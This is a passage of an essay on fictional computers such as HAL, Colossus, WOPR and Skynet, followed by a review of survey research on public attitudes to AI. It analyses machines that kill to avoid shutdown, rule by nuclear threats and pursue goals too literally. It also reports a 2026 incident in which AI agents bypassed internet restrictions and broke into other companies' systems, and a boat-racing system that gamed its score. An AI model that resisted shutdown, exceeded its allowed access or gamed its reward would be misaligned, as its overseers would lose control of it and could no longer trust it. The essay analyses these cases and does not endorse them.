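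The simplest alternative is that HAL kills to avoid disconnection. This fits the timing much better, since he harms nobody until he lip-reads the astronauts' plan to disconnect him. It also explains why he kills the sleeping crew, who could have helped Bowman carry out the plan. When Bowman is locked outside, HAL mentions the plan but not the secret.

*Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), an essay from the 1990s by the philosopher Daniel Dennett with a later introduction by David Stork, considers whether HAL could plead self-defence. Dennett would argue in court that Bowman committed assault but not murder when he disconnected HAL, because he removed the memory modules without smashing them. The sequel supports this, since Chandra revives HAL. But HAL may not have known that he could be revived, so he may have believed he was fighting for his life.

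However, HAL may have wanted to survive only so that he could finish the mission. He tells Bowman that it is too important to jeopardise, and he couldn't finish it if he were switched off. Dennett thinks that if HAL believed the mission depended on him, he was in the same moral dilemma as a person who has devoted their life to something. Researchers who test whether language models resist being shut down have the same difficulty telling whether a model resists for the sake of self-preservation or to finish its task.

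Kubrick attributed HAL's behavior to pride. He told Gelmis that HAL had a breakdown because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". The Conversation describes the film similarly, as the story of a computer that makes a mistake, won't admit it and blames people. Pride would explain why Poole dies on his way to put the unit back, which might have proved HAL wrong. But HAL himself suggested putting the unit back, so he seems to have believed his own report, at least until he learned what would happen to him if it was false. Pride also can't explain the original mistake, because HAL had nothing to be ashamed of until he made it.

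HAL's original mistake may need little explanation. The H in HAL stands for "heuristically", and a heuristic program saves time by ignoring possibilities that look unpromising, so it will occasionally miss something. Dennett therefore thinks the weakest point in Clarke's story is the claim that such a computer cannot make mistakes. He quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in the 1940s that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent.

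HAL monitors thousands of parts. If he checks 10,000 of them once a day, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, he will raise a false alarm about once every hundred days. He would deserve his reputation for reliability, but he would still probably be wrong at least once on the way to Jupiter.

A weakness in the program doesn't easily explain HAL's error, because Mission Control's 9000 computer should have made the same error if it ran the same program on the same data. The difference could have been a damaged component in HAL, or the strain of keeping the mission's purpose secret from people he talked to every day.

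There is also disagreement about whether HAL has a conscience. Mind Matters (2026) contrasts Clarke's guilty HAL with what it takes to be Kubrick's version, a robot that simply ranks its orders, and finds the second more believable. Kubrick doesn't seem to have thought of HAL that way. In a February 1966 draft that Abrams found in the archive, Kubrick called HAL "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure".

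Reactor's *HAL Is Not an Evil Robot* (2026), an essay by K. J. Khan, calls HAL amoral, with no conscience and only the goal of completing the mission. A reader objected in the comments that Khan had quoted the line about killing without pity but left out the preceding paragraphs, where Clarke describes HAL's guilt at length. Khan partly conceded the point, but replied that HAL agonises over hiding the truth, not over killing the crew. I think that reply is right about the novel's HAL and matches the logic problem, because his conscience covers only honesty.

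Conflicting rules therefore only partly explain HAL's behavior. In Clarke's first novel about HAL, they cause his breakdown, but he kills because he is threatened with disconnection. In *2010*, they account for both the breakdown and the killings. In Kubrick's film, they are a reasonable guess, based on Floyd's recording and HAL's odd conversation with Bowman just before HAL reports the fault, but HAL's words and actions give more support to self-preservation.

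### Minsky, Good and IBM

Kubrick wanted the science to be right and consulted several computer experts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, recalled in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001* that Kubrick first approached him about computer graphics. Kubrick hoped to use them for the ship's screens but decided that animators could do it better by hand. He also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to have very good voices by then but doubted that they would understand much of what they said.

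Minsky had little to do with HAL's character. He told Web of Stories that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew only that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. His most visible contribution was to the pods, one of which HAL uses to kill Poole. Minsky sketched their mechanical hands, and Kubrick had them built exactly as drawn.

The other adviser on AI was the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people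 needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Abrams concludes from the drafts that Kubrick wrote most of HAL's part himself. That makes it hard to believe an article on Longterm Wiki that gives Good most of the credit for creating HAL and says Kubrick and Clarke probably had little to do with it. HAL isn't much like Good's machine, either. He never designs a successor, and he loses to Bowman because he doubts that a man without a helmet can get in through the emergency airlock. Good's worry that such a machine might not be docile does fit HAL, but Kubrick could have found a disobedient computer in many older stories.

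IBM helped too. In a September 1965 memo, reproduced in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, Kubrick asked for a "mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon, and wondered whether IBM could lend him one. A year later he worried that the company didn't know his story was about "a psychotic computer". His assistant, Roger Caras, told IBM by phone that HAL causes deaths. IBM didn't mind, as long as nobody linked its name to the equipment failure.

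People noticed that each letter of HAL comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM. Abrams cites a critic who put the odds against a coincidence at 8,788 to 1. There are 17,576 possible sets of three letters, and two of them, HAL and JCN, are IBM with every letter shifted one place in the same direction. But those odds apply only if Kubrick and Clarke chose the letters at random. They needed a name the astronauts could call the computer, and Hal is an ordinary man's name. Kubrick and Clarke both denied that the match was deliberate.

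### A better warning than Skynet?

In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) argues that HAL is a more useful warning about AI than Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that tries to wipe out humanity. HAL becomes dangerous because his makers gave him conflicting objectives, not because he hates anyone. Rojas cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thinks a capable machine could cause a catastrophe without evil intentions because people are bad at specifying everything they want.

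Rojas gives the example of a passenger who asks an AI to get to the airport as quickly as possible, without adding that it mustn't run anyone over or drive through a playground. This is a good illustration of literal goal-following when an instruction is incomplete. HAL's problem is different, as Rojas recognises, because HAL's makers gave him an additional order that he couldn't reconcile with the others.

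The real incident that Rojas describes is closer to the airport than to HAL. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI named persistence as one of the causes. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others took increasing risks to complete them. The agents that kept going treated their restrictions as obstacles. HAL does that too once he decides that the crew threaten the mission, but nothing in Rojas's account suggests that the models had orders they couldn't reconcile.

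Khan makes a similar case in her Reactor essay with an older example. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, and it learned to run up a high score without finishing the race. Khan thinks HAL treats his mission the same way. She worries more about chatbots that people come to love, and says that HAL, unlike them, doesn't try to seem more human than he is. Bowman's interview suggests otherwise, since HAL's makers had him act as if he had feelings so that the crew would find him easier to talk to. HAL makes full use of this manner when Bowman starts removing his memory.

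HAL is a better warning than Skynet about badly chosen instructions and about trusting a computer because of its record. The two are more alike in what finally makes them kill. In Rojas's retelling, Skynet also attacks when frightened people try to switch it off.

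## Colossus, WarGames and Skynet: computers in charge of nuclear weapons

HAL could kill only the people within reach of one spaceship. In several stories written between 1966 and 1991, governments give a computer control of their nuclear weapons, and it conquers, endangers or nearly exterminates humanity. The computers have different motives. Colossus wants to keep the peace, the computer in *WarGames* is trying to win a game, Skynet seems to be defending itself, and AM hates people.

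The writers took their setting from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could hit each other with long-range missiles in about half an hour, so a leader would have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. A computer could decide much faster and wouldn't panic.

### Why nobody can switch Colossus off

D. F. Jones, a former British naval officer, published the novel *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent's film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, came out in 1970. In both, the scientist Charles Forbin designs a computer to run America's nuclear defences. The President then tells the world that the computer has taken over and that no human can interfere with it.

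Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), a blog that quotes the film at length, gives the President's reasons for putting Colossus in charge of nuclear weapons. He says that Colossus can absorb more information than any genius and that, because it has no emotions, it can't start a war in a fit of temper. His main reason is that making mistakes "is just what man can no longer afford".

In the novel, the President adds a remark by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, that a man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes but not for two hundred years. A made-up example shows why this is persuasive. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for two hundred years is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. Handing the weapons to a computer replaces that repeated risk with a single gamble on whether the computer works as intended. If that gamble has a 20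 per cent chance of ending in disaster, it is slightly riskier than twenty years of human control (18 per cent) but much safer than two hundred years (87 per cent).

This calculation is a good argument for trying the computer but a poor one for making the trial permanent. Almost as soon as it is running, Colossus gives an order that nobody programmed it to give. If the Americans had built an off switch, they could have shut it down then.

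Forbin's team gave Colossus no off switch because Soviet agents could have used it to turn off America's defences, letting the Soviet Union attack without fear of retaliation. For the same reason, the team spent eleven thousand man-years making Colossus impenetrable. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor, behind a barrier of radiation. Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, points out that an astronaut could disconnect HAL, which came from a space programme, whereas Colossus came from the military. He jokingly advises evil computers to seek funding from agencies that are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself".

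*Colossus*, an essay from a University of Southern California project on computers in film, finds the handover hard to believe and complains that nobody seems to question whether it is wise. That is a fair criticism of the film, in which Forbin assures the public that Colossus can't think creatively. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) reports, however, that in the novel Forbin has misgivings about Colossus before it is activated, but the President is eager to go ahead.

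### How Colossus takes over

Soon after the film's Colossus starts work, it prints "There is another system". The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, which the CIA knew nothing about. Forbin can only say that Colossus may be "built better than we thought".

Colossus then asks for a link to Guardian, in words that sound more like an order. Forbin refuses and tells it not to ask again. When half an hour passes without another request, his team conclude they are still in charge. The President eventually agrees to the link because he wants to learn what the Soviet computer can do. The two machines begin with simple arithmetic, progress to mathematics that no human can follow, and invent their own language.

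Both governments fear that the computers are trading military secrets, so they cut the link. Colossus demands it back. When the President refuses, Colossus fires a missile at a Soviet oil complex and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The governments restore the link in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile heading for Texas, but the other destroys a Soviet town. The Americans tell the public that a missile test went wrong, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

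From then on, Colossus rules by threats. It threatens Moscow to make the Soviet government kill Kuprin, Guardian's designer. It monitors Forbin day and night with cameras and microphones. He wins some privacy by claiming that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress. TCM's *The Forbin Project* prints the dialogue in which Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires sex. When he says every night, it replies, "Not want. Require," and he lowers the number to four.

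Forbin and Markham use these nights to plan a rebellion. When programmers try to overload Colossus during routine maintenance, it has those responsible executed and leaves their bodies on view for a day. The two governments also start replacing the triggers in their missiles with fakes, a job they expect to take three years. Colossus then orders them to re-aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control. This means servicing every missile, so they think Colossus has accidentally sped up their work. But it has been watching them all along, and during a broadcast to the whole world it detonates two of the warheads in their silos. In the novel, it punishes the Americans by destroying Los Angeles.

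Pynadath summarizes the strategy as "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." This is nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation, which the superpowers had been using on each other for years. It works better for Colossus because nobody is left to fire back once Colossus and Guardian cooperate, whereas each superpower had to expect retaliation if it fired.

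According to the University of Southern California essay, Colossus destroys Guardian. But in the dialogue that Sci-Fi Film Fiesta quotes, the two announce that they have become one and speak with "the voice of unity".

### The peace people asked for

In its broadcast, Colossus justifies its rule by the purpose it was built for: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." It says it killed thousands of people to prevent the deaths of millions, and it offers to end famine, overpopulation and disease. It concedes that people will lose their freedom, but argues that freedom is an illusion and that being ruled by a computer hurts human pride less than being ruled by other humans.

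Colossus compares its rule only with nuclear war and human tyranny. It leaves out the possibility that people might have kept the peace themselves, as they had nervously done before it was switched on. Nuclear weapons kill nobody in the film until the computers begin firing them.

The story is a clear case of a computer following its goal literally. Forbin and the President wanted peace and assumed that people would go on governing themselves, but nobody told Colossus to preserve self-government. Strange Horizons gives a similar explanation, that a computer that must guarantee peace has to control people because people start wars. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Colossus* calls the computer a perfect example of a machine that turns on its makers without any sabotage.

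Unlike HAL, Colossus does not seem to have conflicting rules. The President does tell it to obey its superiors, but its makers had gone to enormous trouble to stop anyone from interfering with its decisions, which suggests that they never gave it a rule of obedience on matters of defence. It also never hesitates, whereas conflicting rules made Speedy run in circles and HAL make mistakes. Its makers could not have fixed it by reordering its priorities, because it has only one.

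Colossus's creators thought they had limited it. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* (2015) quotes the novel's assurance that the computer "cannot act at all as long as there is no threat". But Colossus decides what counts as a threat. Any government with an army might start a war one day, so a sufficiently cautious computer will always find a threat and nothing will restrain it.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction offers a different explanation. According to its entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the computer "develops ambitions of its own", and according to its entry on Jones, *Jones, D F*, the computer gains consciousness. Its plans certainly go well beyond preventing war. It orders half a million people off Crete to make room for a larger computer, and when it tells Forbin that he will come to love it, he answers, "Never!"

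But most of these ambitions came from the President. When he introduced Colossus, he promised that peace would let humanity end famine and suffering and bring about "the human millennium", a phrase Colossus repeats in its broadcast. The bigger computer is a means of keeping that promise. Colossus's wish to be loved is the only ambition that is hard to trace to the people who built it.

Jones's sequels partly confirm its prediction. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) is set five years later, when a sect worships the computer, according to Dellinger. Colossus also runs cruel experiments to learn about human emotion, and in one an artist dies trying to save the *Mona Lisa*. Forbin helps disable Colossus, then discovers it had been preparing to defend Earth against Martians. In the last book, people have to switch it back on.

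### WarGames

In *WarGames* (1983), the US government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because many officers won't fire them. In the opening scene, two officers in a missile silo receive an order to launch. The senior man can't bring himself to turn his key, and his junior points a gun at him. The order turns out to be a test, which many other crews have also failed. Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, recounts how a computer specialist named McKittrick then says the men "knew what it meant to turn the key" and persuades the government to take them "out of the loop". WOPR, a computer at the North American air defence headquarters, NORAD, takes over. It spends all day simulating the Third World War and looking for ways to improve its score.

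David Lightman, a teenager looking for new computer games, reaches WOPR by telephone and guesses its password. WOPR suggests chess, but he insists on Global Thermonuclear War and chooses the Soviet side. The officers at NORAD see his missiles on their screens and prepare for a real war. They learn that the attack is simulated, but WOPR keeps playing. When David asks whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?"

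Mandel quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who compares WOPR to a child playing a game, with no understanding of reality and nothing at stake. She thinks this treats games too lightly, because computer games have never been completely separate from the world. The plot gives her some support, since the officers also know of the attack only from a screen and can't tell the game from a war either. Their one advantage over WOPR is knowing that they would die in a war.

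WOPR also follows its goal literally. Its makers programmed it to win, then connected it to real missiles without programming it to distinguish them from simulated ones. McKittrick can't unplug it because the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and would launch their missiles.

David and WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, stop the computer by having it play noughts and crosses against itself. According to IMDb, it learns from a long string of draws that some games are futile. It then runs through every nuclear war it has planned, finds that none has a winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

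That conclusion doesn't follow from the draws alone. If a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a defeat −1, then drawing is as good as not playing, and WOPR has no reason to stop. To reach it, WOPR must also count the dead on its own side as a loss. McKittrick's assistant mentions that it does count the dead, but the result depends on how. Suppose a war would kill 60 million Americans and 100 million Soviet citizens. A computer designed to minimize total deaths would never start it, but one designed to make the enemy lose more people than its own side would score it as a victory by 40 million.

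Some real planners were thinking about how to gain an advantage in a nuclear war. Under the older doctrine of mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed PD-59, a directive that aimed to fight a nuclear war well enough that the enemy would not achieve its goals. As Mandel recounts, the press took this to mean that the government thought such a war could be won, and Falken's argument in the film seems to be a reply to that view. But the world survives in *WarGames* only because none of WOPR's simulations produces a winner, and the lesson from noughts and crosses would not have helped if one had.

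### Skynet

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from 2029, explains Skynet to Sarah Connor in a few lines. He says a defence computer got smart, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese grew up after the war and introduces part of this account with "They say". He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch Skynet off.

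That detail comes from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), in which a reprogrammed Terminator, one of Skynet's robots, tells the story. Computers of the same make have flown bombers with a perfect record, so the government trusts Skynet with strategic defence and removes humans from the decisions. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and starts learning very fast. It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, and its frightened operators try to shut it down. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die in the war.

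Neither film explains why a self-aware computer would mind being switched off. In *T2 and Technology*, Yaeger suggests a reason. He had worked on neural networks, computer programs loosely modelled on the brain, and had checked the script of *Terminator 2* for technical errors. He argues that a learning computer builds a map of the world and eventually notices itself in it. People also taught Skynet to be ruthlessly logical and to run a defence system, so he finds it hard to imagine that it wouldn't defend itself.

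Self-awareness is a weak explanation for Skynet's wish to survive, since a computer could represent itself without wanting anything. The job Skynet was given is a better explanation. A defence computer can't do any job while switched off, and Skynet might well treat operators who try to shut it down as attackers.

Self-defence also explains only the first day of Skynet's attack. Skynet spends the next three decades hunting survivors whose society is already in ruins. Reese's version explains the hunt better, because a computer that must remove every threat, and regards everybody as a threat, has a reason to continue until nobody is left. On that reading, Skynet is following its instructions too literally, much as Colossus did. It might equally just hate people. Skynet has no lines in either film, and the audience sees almost nothing of it except the robots it sends, so the films provide very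 little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

### AM

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), America, Russia and China each build an underground computer to manage a war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers becomes self-aware, absorbs the others, and kills everyone except four men and one woman. It calls itself AM, from "I think, therefore I am". When the story begins, it has been torturing the five survivors for 109 years, and it tells them at length how much it hates them.

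Colossus and WOPR don't seek suffering for its own sake. Colossus tells Forbin it will let him live if he obeys, and WOPR offers to play chess. AM tortures its five prisoners only to make them suffer. It starves them, sends monsters after them, twists their bodies, and keeps them alive so that it has someone to hurt. When Ted, the narrator, helps the other four to die, AM turns him into a soft, shapeless creature with no mouth so that he can't kill himself.

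Ted says AM hates people because they made a mind and gave it nothing to do except fight, and because it can't move about or create anything. Better instructions might have kept AM from killing people during the war, but it would still have been a war computer, which it resents.

### The real warning computers

In reality, computers took over much of the work of detecting attacks, but American presidents kept the decision to use nuclear weapons. From the late 1950s, the SAGE system used huge computers to combine reports from many radars and guide fighters towards Soviet bombers. By the time of *WarGames*, computers at NORAD were also processing warnings of missile attacks.

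The computers sometimes gave false alarms. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing. The incident closely resembles the plot of *WarGames*, released less than four years later. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms.

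On 26 September 1983, a few months after WarGames opened, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' alarm. A computer with Colossus's job and the same data might have reached the same conclusion, but only if its programmers had anticipated that so small an attack was unlikely.

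The Soviet Union came closer to fiction with Perimeter, a system that began operating in 1985. If leaders switched it on in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, it could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on whether it could ever have fired without those officers. Either way, it was meant to retaliate after an attack and had no power to start a war over a political disagreement.

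Jones's title is also the name of a real computer, the Colossus that British codebreakers used in the Second World War. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta suggests that he may have known about it, but the British government kept the machine secret until the 1970s, and "Colossus" is a fairly obvious name for a giant computer.

### What the plots need

Each of these disasters depends on decisions that people made before the computer did anything wrong.

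| Computer | Who gives it the weapons | Why people can't switch it off | Other computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | The President | Its designers sealed it off from everyone | Joins Guardian over a link that both governments allow |
| WOPR | The US government, on McKittrick's advice | The silos would take a shutdown for an attack | None |
| Skynet | The US government | It strikes back before they can finish | None in the first two films |
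| AM | The governments at war | Not explained | Absorbs its two rivals |

In each story, people choose to give the computer sole control. The President could have kept a veto over Colossus, and NORAD could have had WOPR recommend targets to officers who kept the launch keys. McKittrick treats the missile crews' reluctance to launch as a fault in the system. But when NORAD's screens later fill with missiles that don't exist, Falken saves millions of lives by persuading the general in charge to hold off on a counterattack.

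Leaving out an off switch was also the designers' choice, though a less foolish one, since an enemy might use it. They could have made the switch hard for a spy to use by requiring several people in different places to act together. *WarGames* has the most realistic obstacle to shutting the computer down. WOPR has a plug, but its makers programmed the silos to treat silence from headquarters as an attack, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by destroying headquarters.

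The speed of missiles is the best excuse for automation, because no designer could reduce it. But a country has to fire within minutes only if it expects to lose its weapons by waiting. From 1960, the United States had missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not easily find and destroy, so a president could wait to see whether an attack was real.

Jones's story begins with two computers on opposite sides, Colossus and Guardian. This should have been safer than having one, because each might have restrained the other, much as a second 9000 computer on Earth catches HAL's mistake in *2001*. But the governments connect Colossus and Guardian, which then share a single set of plans and control all the missiles.

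Nobody in these stories chooses how intelligent the computers become. Colossus surprises its designer, and Skynet's operators are terrified by how much it has learned in 25 days. But a computer that had the missiles would not need superhuman intelligence to follow Pynadath's one-line strategy. The President in *The Forbin Project* says that without its weapons Colossus is "just a souped-up adding machine". He is probably underrating it, but he is right that its power comes from the weapons.

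## What audiences take from these stories: surveys and experiments

In March 2020, researchers asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About a tenth mentioned science fiction, and *The Terminator* or Skynet came up more often than any other work, even though Skynet has no lines in the first two *Terminator* films.

It is hard to show that films about all-powerful computers change people's opinions of AI. In some surveys, people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of AI. In others, they are more enthusiastic about new technology or no different from anyone else. People freely borrow images from the films, but most don't seem to treat the films as forecasts.

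### How typical is the tyrant?

People can learn to fear computers from a film only if its computers are frightening, so researchers have counted what fiction contains, a method called content analysis. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) had experts from a Japanese association of science-fiction writers and critics choose 115 fictional AI systems. Two experts scored each system on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for friendliness to humans, consciousness, ability to learn and other qualities. The researchers then statistically sorted systems with similar scores into four groups.

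| Group | Systems | Average friendliness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy, several robots in *I, Robot* |
| Infrastructure, such as networks that run buildings | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |
| "Buddies", such as intelligent vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000, the fighter plane Yukikaze |

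The average friendliness score over all 115 is about 0.73, which is much friendlier than Colossus or AM. The infrastructure group, which is closest to the all-powerful computer, scores 0.82 even though it includes Skynet. The differences between groups could be due to chance, because friendliness varied so much within each group.

These scores show how varied fictional AI is, but not which kinds people usually encounter. When several systems were alike, the experts kept only the original, so imitations of Skynet would not have been counted separately. Of the 115 systems, 93 come from novels and only seven from films, and nearly half are from Japan. Every system in the infrastructure group dates from 1970 or later, so the group cannot include Multivac or the Colossus of Jones's novel.

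In *Great Expectations?* (2019), Horstmann and Krämer asked 433 people, mostly young Europeans, about 25 robots from 16 well-known films and series. Respondents liked one group of eight robots, including R2-D2, WALL-E and Data, and disliked another group of nine, including HAL, Ultron and the original Terminator. The other eight did not fit clearly into either group.

Viewers don't always consider a portrayal of AI negative when a critic would. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), asking how various works portray AI. For *2001*, in which HAL kills four people, 21 per cent called the portrayal positive, 19 per cent negative and 46 per cent a mix. Even for the *Terminator* films, more people chose "a mix of both" (40 per cent) than "negative" (35 per cent), which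 is reasonable because the hero of the second film is a Terminator.

Nearly 15 per cent of this decade's films depict AI in some way, up from about 5 per cent in the early 2000s, according to a count by the Substack publication Stat Significant. OpenAI's newsletter *R2 or T2?* cites the count and adds that the good machines "pale in comparison" to the bad ones, but doesn't give numbers for each. Tyrannical machines are probably a minority in science fiction as a whole, and much more prominent among the films that most people can name.

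### Cultivation theory

Most of the research on viewers draws on cultivation theory, the idea that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shifts people's beliefs about the real world closer to those portrayals. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. Their best-known example was violent crime. It is far more common on television than in most people's lives, so the theory predicts that people who watch a lot of television will overestimate their chance of becoming a victim.

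According to this theory, a single programme matters very little compared with seeing the same message hundreds of times over many years. To test this, researchers first identify the recurring message. They then ask people how much they watch and what they believe, and check whether heavy viewers' beliefs are closer to the message than light viewers' are, after adjusting for differences such as age and education.

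Gerbner studied television as a whole. Later researchers argued that genres matter more, because someone who watches space adventures every night gets a different picture of the world from someone who watches cookery programmes. Recent work has extended Gerbner's theory to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. For example, *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats news and entertainment as separate influences.

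Cultivation theory is hard to apply to AI because science fiction is inconsistent about whether machines are dangerous, as R2-D2 and Skynet show, whereas television's portrayal of crime is fairly consistent. Both kinds of story do portray machines as extremely capable. If science fiction cultivates any belief about AI, the belief that machines will be extremely capable seems more likely than fear of them.

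### What people say when they hear "AI"

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, is the best-known British survey. Its 1,078 respondents came from an online panel that matched the UK population in age, region and other respects. The researchers asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 people answered. Of these answers, 42 per cent were plausible, meaning they mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding. A quarter mentioned robots.

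Since only 622 people answered, the plausible descriptions came from about a quarter of the whole sample. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title nearly repeats the wording of the question, and two named *The Terminator*.

Cave and colleagues also showed people eight short predictions, four hopeful and four frightening, and asked whether they had met each one before, how they felt about it, and whether it was likely to come true. These are the results for three of them:

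| Prediction | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

The researchers call the last prediction "uprising", but the sentence that respondents read doesn't mention rebellion. Someone who expects computers to outperform people at most jobs soon, but to keep obeying them, could call it likely. The result therefore does not show that 30 per cent of the British public expected a rebellion like Skynet's. Forster's worry about dependence was also better known than the worry about powerful computers, and it concerned more people.

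Fiction features more in the American survey from March 2020, perhaps because respondents were asked for the first thing that came to mind. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 203 of the 1,936 respondents mentioned science fiction. Of these, 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, 15 *I, Robot*, ten HAL or *2001*, and five *Star Trek*. Only 56 of the 1,936, or 3 per cent, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

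People who named a film were not noticeably more hostile to AI. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. People who described AI as dangerous or out of control scored about a quarter of a point lower than otherwise similar people, while those who mentioned science fiction differed by only 0.03 points, a negligible amount.

Interviews help explain why someone can bring up Skynet without fearing it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Fifty mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. About a third used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario. Asked to describe a bad future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!"

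The same students mostly rejected these scenarios as predictions. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest thought it exaggerated problems that might be real, and tended to place the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away.

Earlier British research on other technologies had similar results. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the field by one of the two Budapest interviewers, describes a 2008 study by Emmy Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger. They listened to 20 focus groups discuss genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. People often referred to science fiction, but many did so ironically, as a joke or a metaphor.

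The films seemed to limit what the Budapest students could imagine. They described machine dictatorships and civil wars in some detail, while their good futures contained smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the shortage of hopeful stories. Another possible reason is that disasters such as a robot war have a plot, which makes them easier to describe than improvements such as better healthcare. Several students made this point themselves when they explained why films are so gloomy.

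### Do science-fiction viewers fear AI more?

Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015, and about 26 per cent reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. According to Pintér, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, and the relationship was of moderate strength. Similarly, in Horstmann and Krämer's European sample, people who knew a larger number of hostile robots from films more strongly expected real robots to become a threat.

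Brewer and colleagues reached a different result with a better design. They interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later to measure how each person's opinion had changed. People who watched more science fiction at the start did not become more or less supportive of AI. Support rose by an estimated 0.02 points, plus or minus about 0.06, for each step on the viewing scale, which goes from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day" in three steps. Even at the low end of the margin of error, people who watched almost daily would have lost only about 0.12 points on the five-point support scale compared with those who hardly watched.

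The average combines different results for different groups. People who watched a lot of science fiction became more supportive if they often followed technology news, but less supportive if they often talked about technology with friends and family.

According to the published coefficients, each step up in viewing goes with about 0.20 points more support among people who follow technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talk about technology. Among people with the opposite habits, it goes with about 0.25 points less support, and among people with average habits, support barely changes with viewing. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, encourages viewers to think of the friendly machines, while conversation may remind them of the hostile ones. But few people have either combination of habits, and adding these combinations to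 the analysis explained less than one per cent more of the variation in opinion.

Nader and colleagues found that people who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were somewhat more likely than others to believe that AI could take their jobs or run surveillance on them. They were no more likely to believe that it could take over the world. If films were the main cause of people's fears, one would expect the opposite, because a takeover is the most cinematic of the three.

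The same researchers also compared people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who thought it doesn't. They report that the first group was 1.3 times as likely to believe in a takeover, with a p-value of 0.005. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the groups don't really differ. But the paper's printed counts show that 108 of 455 people in the first group (24 per cent) and 33 of 175 in the second (19 per cent) believed in a takeover. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be chance.

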